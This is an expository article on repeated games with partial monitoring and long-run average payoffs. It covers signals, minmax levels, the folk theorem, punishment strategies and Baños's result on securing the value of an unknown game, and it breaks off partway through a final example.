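# Repeated games with partial monitoring and long-run average payoffs

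## The model: a stage game, its repetition and what each player sees

A repeated game is a model in which the same players face the same situation again and again. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, two shops on one street set their prices every morning, or a handful of dealers bid against each other every week. Players can base today's choice on what happened yesterday, so repetition allows threats, promises and gradual learning that a single encounter does not. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) traces the theory to work of the 1950s, 60s and 70s ("supergame" is another word for a repeated game whose rules and payoffs all the players know). The theory's central result is the folk theorem. Roughly, patient players who see everything the others do can sustain any average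 payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets at least the level to which the others could hold them.

The proof requires players to notice when somebody breaks an agreement, and often they cannot. In repeated games with partial monitoring, players see only signals of one another's actions. The model must also specify how players value an infinite stream of payoffs. Much of the literature uses a discounted sum, in which later payoffs count for less. The alternative is the long-run average, which depends only on the lasting pattern of payoffs and is unaffected by any single stage.

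### The stage game

The repeated game is built from a stage game, which is played once. The stage game has a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and each player $i$ has a finite set $X_i$ of actions. All players choose simultaneously. An action profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ contains one action for each player, and $X$ is the set of all profiles. Player $i$'s payoff function $u_i$ assigns a number to each profile, and player $i$ prefers higher payoffs.

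The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each either cooperate (C) or defect (D), with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. The profile (D, D) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one from which neither player gains by changing their own action alone.

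Some games have no equilibrium in which every player chooses a single action with certainty. Players may instead randomise by using a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over their actions. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed actions.

### Repetition and the long-run average

Now let the players meet at stages $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and write $x(t)$ for the profile they choose at stage $t$. The infinite sequence $x(1), x(2), \dots$ is a play. Its first $t$ entries form a history, $h^t = (x(1), \dots, x(t))$. The notation is that of Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, who value a play for player $i$ by

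$$V_i = \liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x(t)).$$

The long-run payoff is the lower limit (liminf), as $T$ grows, of the average payoff over the first $T$ stages. This is the lowest level to which the averages keep returning. The definition uses the lower limit because the averages may never converge.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 1 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at the first stage and then copying player 2's previous action, while player 2 always defects. The play is (C, D) once and then (D, D) forever. Player 2 receives 5 at the first stage and 1 at every later stage, an average of $1 + 4/T$ after $T$ stages, while player 1 averages $1 - 1/T$. Both averages tend to 1 as $T$ grows, so player 2's initial 5 does not affect the long-run payoff, although it would affect a discounted payoff.

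### Signals and strategies

Tit-for-tat requires player 1 to see what player 2 did. In general, each player $i$ receives a signal $s_i(t)$ from some set $S_i$ after stage $t$. A monitoring device determines the signal. It is a sequence of functions $I_i^t : X^t \to S_i$, one for each stage, where $X^t$ is the set of histories of action profiles of length $t$. After history $h^t$, player $i$ receives the signal $s_i(t) = I_i^t(h^t)$.

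A strategy for player $i$ consists of a first action and, for every later stage $t$, a function $f_i^t$ that maps the $t-1$ signals player $i$ has received and the $t-1$ actions player $i$ has taken to the next action. The players' strategies together determine the whole play, because the first actions produce the first signals, these lead to the second actions, and so on. Player $i$'s long-run average payoff is $U_i(f)$ when the players use the strategies $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$. The profile $f$ is an equilibrium of the repeated game if no player $i$ can get more than $U_i(f)$ by switching to another strategy $g_i$ while the others keep to theirs.

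The definition of a strategy assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget a signal they received or an action they took. For strategies without randomness, remembering actions is hardly an extra assumption. Contou-Carrère and Tomala (2010), in *Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring*, point out that a player who follows such a strategy can work out their own past actions from the strategy and the past signals. A player who randomises has to remember which actions were drawn. Many of the works on partial monitoring do allow randomisation, and $f_i^t$ then returns a lottery over actions. By Kuhn's theorem, which relies on perfect recall, it makes no difference whether the player draws one complete plan at random before the start or randomises afresh at each stage.

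Ashlagi and colleagues let the signal depend on the entire history. In earlier work by Ehud Lehrer, which Sorin (1992) surveys in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, the signal after stage $t$ is a function $Q_i(x(t))$ of the latest profile only. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma receives no signal for two stages and after the third learns how many times player 2 has defected so far. Ashlagi and colleagues' model allows this, but Lehrer's does not. In Lehrer's model, later signals do not depend directly on what was played at an earlier stage, so if that stage's signal left a player uncertain, the player can learn more only from how the others behave afterwards.

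Neither set-up requires the signal to include the player's own payoff, so players may not know what they earn. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the example of traders who bargain over units of an asset whose value emerges only at the end. Leaving the payoff out of the signal is useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where player 1's four payoffs are all different and seeing the payoff would therefore reveal what the other player did. Hiding the actions in this game means hiding the payoffs too, and a player who cooperates without any signal cannot tell whether they are earning 3 or 0 a stage. Renault and Tomala call payoffs observable when a player can calculate their payoff from the signal and their own action.

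### From perfect to trivial monitoring

Under perfect monitoring, every player learns the full profile after every stage, so $I_i^t(h^t) = x(t)$. For example, an auction has perfect monitoring if the auctioneer reads out each bid with the bidder's name.

Players see somewhat less under semi-standard monitoring, which Contou-Carrère and Tomala study, following Lehrer. Each player's actions are divided into classes, and after each stage everybody learns the class of each player's action, but not the action itself. For example, a colleague may stay at home, come in and idle, or come in and work. If the others can see only whether the colleague's chair is empty, the last two actions are in the same class. Monitoring is perfect when every class contains a single action, while the others learn nothing about a player whose actions are all in one class.

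Other signals combine the players' actions. In an example from Renault and Tomala, three people vote for one of two alternatives, a lone dissenter wins one euro, and the voters learn only which alternative had the majority. Each voter can work out their own payoff, because anyone who voted against the majority must have been alone. But a voter in the majority cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or which of the other two dissented. The repeated auction of Ashlagi and colleagues is similar. After each round, all bidders learn the highest bid and how many people made it, but they do not see the full list of bids.

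In all these cases monitoring is public, since every player gets the same signal. It is private when each gets their own. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, places the players on a network in which each sees only their neighbours' moves. With three players in a row, the middle one sees the moves of both others, but the two at the ends never see each other's. The leading example in Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) is secret price cutting. A firm cannot observe its rivals' discounts, only its own sales, which are an imperfect guide to those discounts. The signal is also random. The same actions can produce different signals, so a bad month need not mean that anyone cheated. Renault and Tomala allow for this by letting the latest action profile fix only the probabilities of the signals, whereas the devices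 of Ashlagi and colleagues involve no chance.

"Public" and "private" describe who shares a signal, not how informative it is, so a private signal can carry a lot of information or only a little.

The scale ends at trivial monitoring, where a player receives the same signal whatever happens. An example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people in closed rooms who hear nothing and collect their winnings only when the game is over. If they do not randomise, a strategy is just a list of actions fixed in advance, because they receive no information to condition on. Neither can play tit-for-tat, which requires knowing the other's last action.

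### Unknown actions and unknown payoffs

So far the players have known the payoff functions but not what the others did. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, study the opposite case. Monitoring is perfect, so players see every action of every other player, but they do not know how good any action is. For example, each person starts with one private clue about the risks of smoking and then watches who smokes. The effects on health take so long to appear that players do not observe even their own payoffs.

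When only some players know the payoffs, their visible actions can reveal what they know. Renault gives an example of a two-player zero-sum game in which the stage game is one of two equally likely tables. Player 1 wins 1 at top left in the first table, 1 at bottom right in the second, and nothing elsewhere. Player 1 knows which table applies and picks the row, while player 2 picks the column without knowing the table. Both players see every move. If player 1 plays the row that can win, player 2 learns the table after one stage and from then on avoids the column where player 1 can win. Player 1 does better in the long run by ignoring what they know and picking rows with a fair coin, which gives an average of 1/4.

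Both kinds of ignorance can occur at once. Ashlagi and colleagues model this with a set of states. The state $\omega$ determines the payoff functions and may determine the monitoring devices. It stays fixed throughout, and each player gets a signal about it before the first stage. If the players know the probability of each state, the game is Bayesian. If they have no such probabilities, it is pre-Bayesian, and a player may want a strategy that does well in every state.

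One of their examples shows how uncertainty about the game can be entangled with uncertainty about the opponent's action. The row player does not know whether the game is A or B, and after each stage sees only their own payoff. The column player has three actions, a, b and n. Against these, the row player's action a gives payoffs of 1, 6 and 0 in game A, and 5, 0 and 0 in game B. A payoff of 1, 5 or 6 therefore identifies both the game and the opponent's action. A payoff of 0 is consistent with game A and n, game B and b, or game B and n, so it rules out some combinations of game and action but identifies neither.

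### Which histories remain possible

In these models, inference means this kind of elimination. A history is consistent with what player $i$ saw if it contains the actions $i$ took and would have produced exactly the signals $i$ received at each stage. From observation alone, player $i$ can conclude only that the true history is one of the consistent histories.

In the auction, three bidders each choose a bid of 1, 2 or 3. Anna bids 2, and then learns that the top bid was 3 and that one person made it. The other two bidders could have chosen their bids in nine ways. Since exactly one of them bid 3, four combinations remain: (3, 1), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Anna knows she was outbid, but she does not know by whom or what the third bidder offered.

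Anna would have learned less from her payoff alone. Suppose the item is worth 3 to her. The winner gains the difference between value and bid, and tied bidders share that gain on average, so a bid of 2 earns her something if it wins or ties. If her payoff is zero, she can infer that at least one rival bid 3, which is true of five combinations. With the announcement, she can also rule out the combination in which both did.

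What Anna can learn also depends on her own bid. If she bids 2, the possible announcements divide the nine combinations of the others' bids into groups of one, two, one, four and one. If she bids 3, the top bid is always 3, so she learns only how many others also bid 3. This divides the combinations into groups of four, four and one, and she cannot tell whether a player who bid below 3 bid 1 or 2.

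When each signal depends only on the latest stage, the number of possible histories multiplies over time. If Anna bids 2 again next week and hears the same announcement, each of the four possibilities for the first week combines with each of the four for the second, so 16 of the 81 two-week histories remain. When signals also depend on earlier stages, a later signal can give new information about those stages. In the earlier example, player 1 first hears the number of defections after stage 3, when player 2's actions could have followed any of eight patterns. A count of one leaves three of them. If the count after stage 4 is two, player 1 knows that player 2 defected at stage 4 but still does not know at which of the first three stages the earlier defection took place.

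The consistent set does not assign probabilities to Anna's four combinations. To judge one likelier than another, she needs some view of how her rivals choose their bids. If the signals are public and Anna knows which deterministic strategy a rival follows, she can reconstruct every bid the rival made by applying that strategy to the signals. Contou-Carrère and Tomala use the same calculation for a player's own past. The calculation fails if the rival departs from the strategy in a way that leaves the signals unchanged. The main difficulty of the subject is determining how far players can exploit such departures.

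### Feasible payoffs and the minmax level

Two benchmarks depend on the stage game alone, whatever the players see.

A combination of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table, with the same weights for every player. In the repeated game, the weight on an outcome is the share of rounds in which it occurs. If the players of the prisoner's dilemma alternate between (C, D) and (D, C), each averages 2.5. If they repeatedly play (C, C) once and then (D, C) twice, player 1 averages $(3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 13/3$ and player 2 averages $(3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1$. A cycle of suitable length yields any weights that are fractions, and Sorin shows that a sequence of ever better approximations yields irrational weights. On a graph with player 1's payoff on one axis and player 2's on the other, the feasible payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma fill the four-sided figure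 with corners (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1).

The second benchmark is how badly the others can treat a player. The minmax level of player $i$ is

$$v_i = \min_{x_{-i}} \max_{x_i} u_i(x_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The others choose first, so as to hurt $i$, and $i$ then responds as well as possible. They may use mixed actions, and this can matter a lot. Say two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they do not. Against any fixed side player 1 can secure a win, but against a fair toss nothing earns more than 0 on average, so the minmax level is 0.

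In the prisoner's dilemma, let player 2 cooperate with probability $q$. Player 1 then gets $3q$ from cooperating and $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting, so defecting is better for every $q$. Player 2 minimizes player 1's best payoff by setting $q = 0$, which leaves player 1 with 1. The game is symmetric, so both minmax levels are 1, the same as the payoffs in the stage game's equilibrium. In other games the two can differ.

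With three or more players, the minmax level can depend on whether the punishing players can coordinate their lotteries. Renault and Tomala give a three-player game in which the first two players can hold the third to 0 if they randomise separately, and to −1/2 if they randomise together. The usual definition assumes they randomise separately. But Sorin notes that players who receive a common signal that the others do not see can use it to coordinate in secret, and may push a player below the usual minmax level.

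Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax level. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feasible payoffs that meet this condition are those where both players get at least 1. They form a region with corners (1, 1), (1, 13/3), (3, 3) and (13/3, 1). Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same game with the same numbers in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. The region includes the heavily lopsided pair (4.3, 1.01) but not (4.9, 1.01), because player 1 can average at most about 4.327 when player 2 averages 1.01.

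## From 1959: valuing an endless stream of payoffs, and the folk theorem

By the folk theorem, players of the prisoner's dilemma who see every action can sustain any point of this region in equilibrium. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s although nobody had published it. It considers only players who deviate alone, but in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) recalls a related theorem from 1959 about players who deviate as a group. An outcome survives every group deviation in the repeated game exactly when no group could guarantee all its members something better in the stage game.

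Both theorems depend on a way to value an endless stream of payoffs, and taking the lower limit of the running averages is one of several ways to do this.

### Averages that never settle

Suppose a player earns 1 at the first stage, 0 at the next two, 1 at the next four, 0 at the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. Write $A_T$ for the average over the first $T$ stages. After 3 stages the player has earned 1 in total, so $A_3 = 1/3$. The next four stages raise the average to $A_7 = 5/7$, and the eight after that lower it to $A_{15} = 5/15 = 1/3$.

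The pattern continues forever, because every block is longer than all the earlier blocks together. A block of zeros ends at each stage $4^m - 1$, when the total is $(4^m - 1)/3$ and the average is exactly 1/3. The next block adds $4^m$ ones and ends at stage $2 \cdot 4^m - 1$, when the average is

$$\frac{4^{m+1} - 1}{3\,(2 \cdot 4^m - 1)},$$

which approaches 2/3 as $m$ grows.

The lower limit (liminf) and the upper limit (limsup) are the two ends of this swing:

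$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} A_T = \lim_{T \to \infty} \inf_{S \ge T} A_S = \tfrac13, \qquad \limsup_{T \to \infty} A_T = \lim_{T \to \infty} \sup_{S \ge T} A_S = \tfrac23 .$$

A player who uses the limsup thus counts on the highest level to which the averages keep returning.

A Banach limit is a rule $L$ that assigns a single number to every bounded sequence. That number always lies between the sequence's liminf and limsup, so it equals the ordinary limit where there is one. The rule is linear, so in particular $L(a + b) = L(a) + L(b)$, and dropping the first term of a sequence does not change the number assigned to it. The usual proof that such rules exist relies on the axiom of choice and gives no formula for any of them. Different Banach limits can also give the same sequence different values. For every number from 1/3 to 2/3, some Banach limit assigns that number to the averages of this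 stream.

The uniform criterion is stricter. Under it, a stream has value $v$ only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $T_0$ such that $A_T$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ for all $T \ge T_0$. For a single stream this is just convergence, so the stream of blocks has no uniform value. When applied to strategies, the criterion adds a condition on deviations. In a uniform equilibrium the averages converge, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a horizon $T_0$, the same for all deviations, beyond which none gains more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

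### What the lower limit ignores

If the payoffs at $K$ stages change by at most $M$ each, the average over $T$ stages changes by at most $KM/T$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows. Changing the payoffs at finitely many stages therefore doesn't affect the long-run average. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, call payoffs with this property tail-measurable. They point out that a player's minmax level is then the same after every history, even one in which the others have exploited that player for a thousand stages.

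Infinitely many stages can have no effect on the long-run average payoff if they become rare enough. For example, the stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on include at most $1 + \log_2 T$ of the first $T$, a share that tends to zero as $T$ grows. A player who cheats only at those stages cheats infinitely often but gains nothing in the long-run average.

The liminf is also not additive. Swapping 0 and 1 in the stream of blocks gives a second stream whose averages swing between the same two levels, so its liminf is also 1/3. The two streams add up to 1 in every period, so the liminf of their sum is 1, while their separate liminfs add up to only 2/3. In general, the liminf of a sum is at least the sum of the liminfs.

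This matters for zero-sum games. In the coin game of the previous section, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and pays 1 if they do not. Suppose the sides match throughout the blocks of ones and differ throughout the blocks of zeros. Player 1's averages then swing between −1/3 and 1/3, and player 2's are their negatives, so both players have a liminf of −1/3. If both players use the liminf, the repeated game is therefore not zero-sum, even though each stage is. It is zero-sum if one player uses the liminf and the other the limsup, because $\limsup(-A_T) = -\liminf A_T$. It is also zero-sum if both use the same Banach limit.

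When players randomise, the value can also depend on whether the expectation is taken before or after the limit. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start selects either the stream of blocks or its mirror image. Before the toss, the expected payoff at every stage is 1/2, so the expected averages and their liminf are also 1/2. But the averages of each stream have a liminf of 1/3, so the expected liminf is 1/3. For bounded payoffs, the expected liminf never exceeds the liminf of the expected averages. Ehud Lehrer, in the work on signals mentioned earlier, takes the expectation first, as do Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, who study learning algorithms that play repeated games. Flesch and Solan value each realised play and then take the expectation.

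### Discounting and overtaking

A discounted payoff always exists. With discount factor $\delta < 1$, the normalised value of a stream $a_1, a_2, \dots$ is

$$D_\delta = (1 - \delta) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} a_t .$$

The factor $1 - \delta$ puts the value on the scale of a single stage, so a constant stream of 3s is worth 3. As $\delta$ rises towards 1, the player becomes more patient, and the discounted values end up between the two limits of the averages:

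$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} A_T \;\le\; \liminf_{\delta \to 1} D_\delta \;\le\; \limsup_{\delta \to 1} D_\delta \;\le\; \limsup_{T \to \infty} A_T .$$

To see why, rearrange the sum to get $D_\delta = (1-\delta)^2 \sum_{T} T \delta^{T-1} A_T$. The discounted value is a weighted average of the running averages, with weights that add up to 1. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the total weight on any finite number of horizons goes to 0, so only the late averages matter. If the running averages converge, the discounted value therefore converges to the same limit. On the stream of blocks, $D_\delta$ doesn't converge either, but it ends up moving only between about 0.497 and 0.503, because discounting blends several blocks at once.

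The overtaking criterion compares streams without giving either a number. A player prefers stream $a$ to stream $b$ if

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - b_t) > 0,$$

that is, if the running total of $a$ eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount. The stream 5, 1, 1, 1, … overtakes 1, 1, 1, 1, …, although both have a long-run average of 1. An early gain thus counts, and it counts as much as a late one. The drawback is that some streams cannot be ranked. Between the stream of blocks and its mirror image the lead changes hands at every block, so neither overtakes the other.

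### The folk theorem under perfect monitoring

Start with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which pays each player 3. Let both players use the grim trigger strategy: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect forever. Suppose player 1 first defects at stage $k$. Player 1 earns 3 at each of the first $k-1$ stages, 5 at stage $k$, and at most 1 at every later stage, so the average after $T$ stages is at most

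$$\frac{3(k-1) + 5 + (T - k)}{T},$$

which tends to 1. Deviating lowers player 1's long-run payoff from 3 to at most 1. The size of the gain at stage $k$ plays no role, and it could as well have been a million.

With discounting, the one-time gain from defecting matters. Defecting at once against grim trigger yields $5(1-\delta) + \delta$, which is no more than the 3 from cooperating only if $\delta \ge 1/2$, so less patient players cannot sustain cooperation this way.

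The general proof replaces mutual cooperation with an agreed play. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs $(w_1, \dots, w_n)$, the players can cycle through action profiles in proportions that make their average payoffs converge to $(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Each player follows this play as long as everybody else has. If player $i$ is the first to deviate, the others switch forever to the mixed actions that hold $i$ to the minmax level $v_i$. From then on, $i$'s expected payoff is at most $v_i$ per stage. The earlier stages don't affect the long-run average, so the deviation yields at most $v_i$, which is no more than $w_i$.

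If several players deviate at the same stage, any rule for choosing whom to punish works, because an equilibrium only has to deter deviations by a single player. Flesch and Solan have the other players punish the lowest-numbered deviator. Their version of the proof covers not only averages but every bounded and measurable payoff that is unaffected by changes in finitely many stages. It allows a small error $\varepsilon$ because players may be able to enforce the minmax level only approximately.

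Conversely, no equilibrium gives player $i$ less than $v_i$. If $i$ knows the others' strategies and sees all past actions, $i$ can work out the mixed actions the others will use next and choose a best response, which earns at least $v_i$ in expectation at every stage. But when the averages do not converge, the players' lower limits need not form a feasible combination, as with the pair (−1/3, −1/3) in the coin game. One remedy is to require averages to converge in equilibrium and to use the lower limit only to judge deviations.

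To punish a departure from the agreed play, the players must all notice it and know who departed, because the punishment depends on the culprit. Perfect monitoring ensures both.

The choice of criterion affects which payoffs at the edge of the region can be sustained in equilibrium. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma repeat the cycle (C, C), (D, C), (D, C), which pays player 2 an average of 1, exactly the minmax level. This is an equilibrium under the long-run average, since player 2 cannot get more than 1 by deviating. Under overtaking, however, player 2 gains by defecting at every stage. Player 2 then earns 5 at the first stage and 1 at each later one, and this total stays at least 2 ahead of the total from the cycle. Punishment cannot cancel the initial gain, because it leaves player 2 no worse off than following the cycle would. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem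 in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the general reason that averages sustain more outcomes than overtaking does: a player prefers a deviation under averages only if it brings a gain in infinitely many periods.

### Making the punishments credible

Grim trigger relies on a threat to punish forever. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is credible, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game, and a player who expects the other to defect has no better action than defecting. Aumann gives a game in which a permanent punishment is not credible. Rowena divides some money evenly or greedily, and Colin at the same time either acquiesces or punishes, which destroys everything. Rowena's payoff comes first:

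| | Colin: acquiesce | Colin: punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: evenly** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: greedily** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |

Colin can deter Rowena from dividing greedily by threatening to punish her forever if she does it once. But if she does it anyway, carrying out the threat would give Colin 0 at every stage, although he could get at least 1 by acquiescing. The two strategies form an equilibrium only because Colin never has to carry out the threat. Reinhard Selten's refinement, perfect equilibrium, rules this out by requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium after every history, including histories that nobody expects.

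According to Aumann, he and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1976 that the folk theorem still holds under this stricter requirement, and Ariel Rubinstein independently proved a similar result at the same time. The key change in both proofs is that the punishment ends. Both appeared in full much later, Aumann and Shapley's in *Long-term competition* (1994), which grew out of interest in modelling lasting rivalry between nations.

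Suppose Colin punishes for ten stages after each greedy division, and then both return to the even split. If Rowena is greedy every time the even split resumes, she earns 100 once and 0 ten times in every eleven stages, an average of about 9.1, whereas being fair earns her 10. When Colin carries out a punishment, he earns 0 for ten stages and 10 at every stage afterwards. His long-run average is still 10, the same as if he had not punished, because the punishment takes up only finitely many stages.

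Whatever has happened so far, Colin expects to finish at most one more punishment, because Rowena's strategy prescribes a return to the even split after every history. He would spend most of his life punishing if she offended forever, but equilibrium only requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' strategies, and hers does not have her offend forever.

The same argument works for any stage game. After any history, a player who is supposed to punish someone else must do so for only finitely many stages, so shirking cannot raise the player's average. The players therefore need to punish only departures from the agreed play itself, for long enough to bring the offender's average back down. If the agreement gives a player exactly the minmax level, no fixed length of punishment is enough, but punishments that grow longer with each offence are.

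Under overtaking, ten stages without income do matter to Colin. If he let the offence pass and Rowena went back to dividing evenly, his total would be permanently 100 higher. He therefore needs a reason to punish. In the solution Aumann describes, if Colin fails to punish Rowena, she must punish him by dividing greedily, and any player who fails to carry out a prescribed punishment becomes the next target. Fudenberg and Maskin associate this chain of punishments with Rubinstein's treatment of overtaking. They also note that both original proofs assumed players could see each other's lotteries and not just the resulting actions, and they show how to drop this assumption.

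Discounting is harder to handle, because each punishment in the chain may have to be harsher than the one before, which is impossible if payoffs are bounded and the distant future hardly counts. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward players who carry out a punishment. With two players, they obtain every payoff pair strictly above the minmax levels once $\delta$ is close enough to 1. With more players, they assume that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player can be rewarded without rewarding another. Without this assumption, some payoffs that are sustainable without discounting may be impossible to sustain for any $\delta < 1$.

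### The objection from finite horizons

The long-run average does not depend on the payoffs in any finite number of stages, so it ignores everything that happens within any given lifetime. By this criterion, a player who earns 0 for a million stages and 1 ever after does better than one who earns 0.9 throughout. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the problem clearly. If both players know that the game will end after stage $T$, they have no reason to cooperate at stage $T$, so nothing they do at stage $T-1$ can affect the last stage, and so on back to the start. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, defection at every stage is then the only equilibrium, however large $T$ is.

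The uniform criterion offers a partial reply. Against grim trigger, the best a player can do in a game of $T$ stages is to cooperate until the last stage and then defect, which adds 2 to the total payoff and $2/T$ to the average. In a game of 200 stages or more, no deviation raises the average by more than 0.01. Cooperation therefore comes as close to an equilibrium as desired once the game is long enough, though it is never an exact equilibrium of a finite game. This reply depends on players passing up gains this small. Players who pursue any gain, however small, will still defect at the last stage and, by backward induction, at every earlier one.

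Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, report that Aumann and Michael Maschler defended the long-run average on similar lines. The players may not know when the game will end, or may find it too cumbersome to take the end into account, so they need a rule of thumb that is nearly optimal in every sufficiently long game. For games in which one player knows more than the other, Aumann and Maschler constructed strategies that are nearly optimal both in all long finite games and under discounting with sufficiently patient players.

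How long is sufficiently long depends on the case. If a player receives 0 per stage for a million stages and 1 per stage thereafter, the player's average payoff exceeds a steady 0.9 only after ten million stages. The uniform criterion guarantees that such a threshold exists but does not limit its size.

Under perfect monitoring, the lower limit, the upper limit and the uniform criterion all give the same equilibrium payoffs. Later work showed that with signals, the lower and upper limits can give different equilibrium payoffs.

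### Equal payoffs without discounting

Some results hold for the long-run average but not for any discount factor, however close to 1. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies relations between the two players' payoffs that one player can enforce whatever the other does. Its example for the undiscounted game is tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

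Suppose player 1 plays tit-for-tat. When player 2 first defects, player 1 is still cooperating, so player 2's total goes 5 ahead. Player 1 then defects until player 2 cooperates again, and at that stage player 1 gains 5 and player 2 gains nothing, which makes the totals level. Player 2's lead is therefore always 0 or 5, so the players' averages after $T$ stages differ by at most $5/T$, and their long-run payoffs are equal. Dimou and McAvoy assume that the averages converge, but the bound holds at every $T$, so the lower limits of the two players' averages are equal even if the averages don't converge.

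With discounting, the 5 that player 2 gains first is worth more than the 5 that player 1 gets back later, so a player 2 who always defects stays ahead by $5(1-\delta)$. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no other strategy can enforce equal payoffs in the discounted prisoner's dilemma either. But a player can enforce some unequal payoffs if $\delta$ is high enough. By their formula, a player can secure twice the opponent's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 if $\delta$ is at least 7/9, and 1.1 times that surplus if $\delta$ is at least about 0.963. The threshold approaches 1 as the ratio approaches 1.

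### Payoffs beyond the average

Players may also care about long-run features other than the average. Castellon Koltun and colleagues mention an investor who dislikes fluctuations between periods, and a research project whose success depends on whether breakthroughs occur often enough. Such payoffs can still be tail-measurable, in which case the punishment argument applies, but the set of equilibrium payoffs changes.

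*Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) characterises the equilibrium payoffs when the payoff depends on the play as a whole, so that there are no stage payoffs to offset one another. They are the weighted averages of payoffs from plays that are each individually rational. With long-run averages, by contrast, an agreement may include stages that are bad for a player, such as (C, D) for player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as other stages make up for them.

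Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma receive the payoffs of the profile they eventually settle on forever, or 1 each if they never settle. Both minmax levels are still 1. Settling on (D, C) gives player 2 a payoff of 0, so no equilibrium can include it, and only (3, 3) and (1, 1) remain. The set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks from the four-sided region to the line segment between those two points. To reach the midpoint (2, 2), both players can choose their first action with a fair coin, then settle on cooperation if the actions match and on defection if they do not. Neither player can change the odds alone, and the first move itself has no effect on the payoff.

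The change has a larger effect in games where only player 1 knows the payoffs. Aumann and Maschler showed that under the long-run average, a zero-sum game of this kind has a value, an amount that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can hold player 1 to. They compute it from an auxiliary game in which neither player knows the payoffs. In Renault's example with two tables, where player 2 thinks the first table has probability $p$, the auxiliary game is worth $p(1-p)$ to player 1. The value of the original game is the smallest concave function of $p$ that is never below the value of the auxiliary game. Since $p(1-p)$ is already concave, player 1 gains nothing by using the information, and at $p = 1/2$ the value is the 1/4 found earlier. Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove that the same formula gives what player 1 can guarantee under any bounded, measurable payoff that does not change when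 finitely many stages are altered. But they also construct games with such payoffs in which player 2 cannot hold player 1 to that amount, so these games have no value.

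## From 1968: securing a long-run average in an unknown game

In the games of Aumann and Maschler, the uninformed player knows which payoff tables are possible and how likely each one is. In 1968 Alfredo Baños studied what he called pseudo-games, in which player 1 knows much less. Player 1 knows only their own list of actions and sees only their own payoff after each stage. They do not know the payoff table or how many actions player 2 has, and they never see player 2's actions. Player 2 knows the payoff table and sees everything player 1 has done.

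In the long run, this ignorance costs player 1 nothing. Let $v$ be the value of the zero-sum game, the amount per stage that player 1 could secure if they knew the table, and let $a_t$ be player 1's payoff at stage $t$. Baños proved that player 1 has a strategy such that, whatever player 2 does,

$$\Pr\left(\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \ge v\right) = 1 .$$

The theorem assumes that player 1 has finitely many actions. Player 2 may have infinitely many, and the payoff for a given pair of actions may be random, as long as its expected square stays below a bound common to all pairs.

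The game need not be zero-sum, because player 1 can treat everyone else as a single hostile opponent. With two players, $v$ is player 1's minmax level. The earlier argument that no equilibrium gives a player less than this level assumed that the player knows the others' strategies and sees their actions. Baños's theorem shows that seeing one's own payoffs is enough. With more players, the theorem secures only the level to which the others could hold player 1 by randomising together. In Renault and Tomala's three-player example, that level is −1/2 rather than 0.

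### Tests that an opponent can exploit

Consider this game, in which player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 chooses top with probability 1/4, the expected payoff is 3/4 against either column, and this is the value of the game. But player 1 cannot calculate it without the table.

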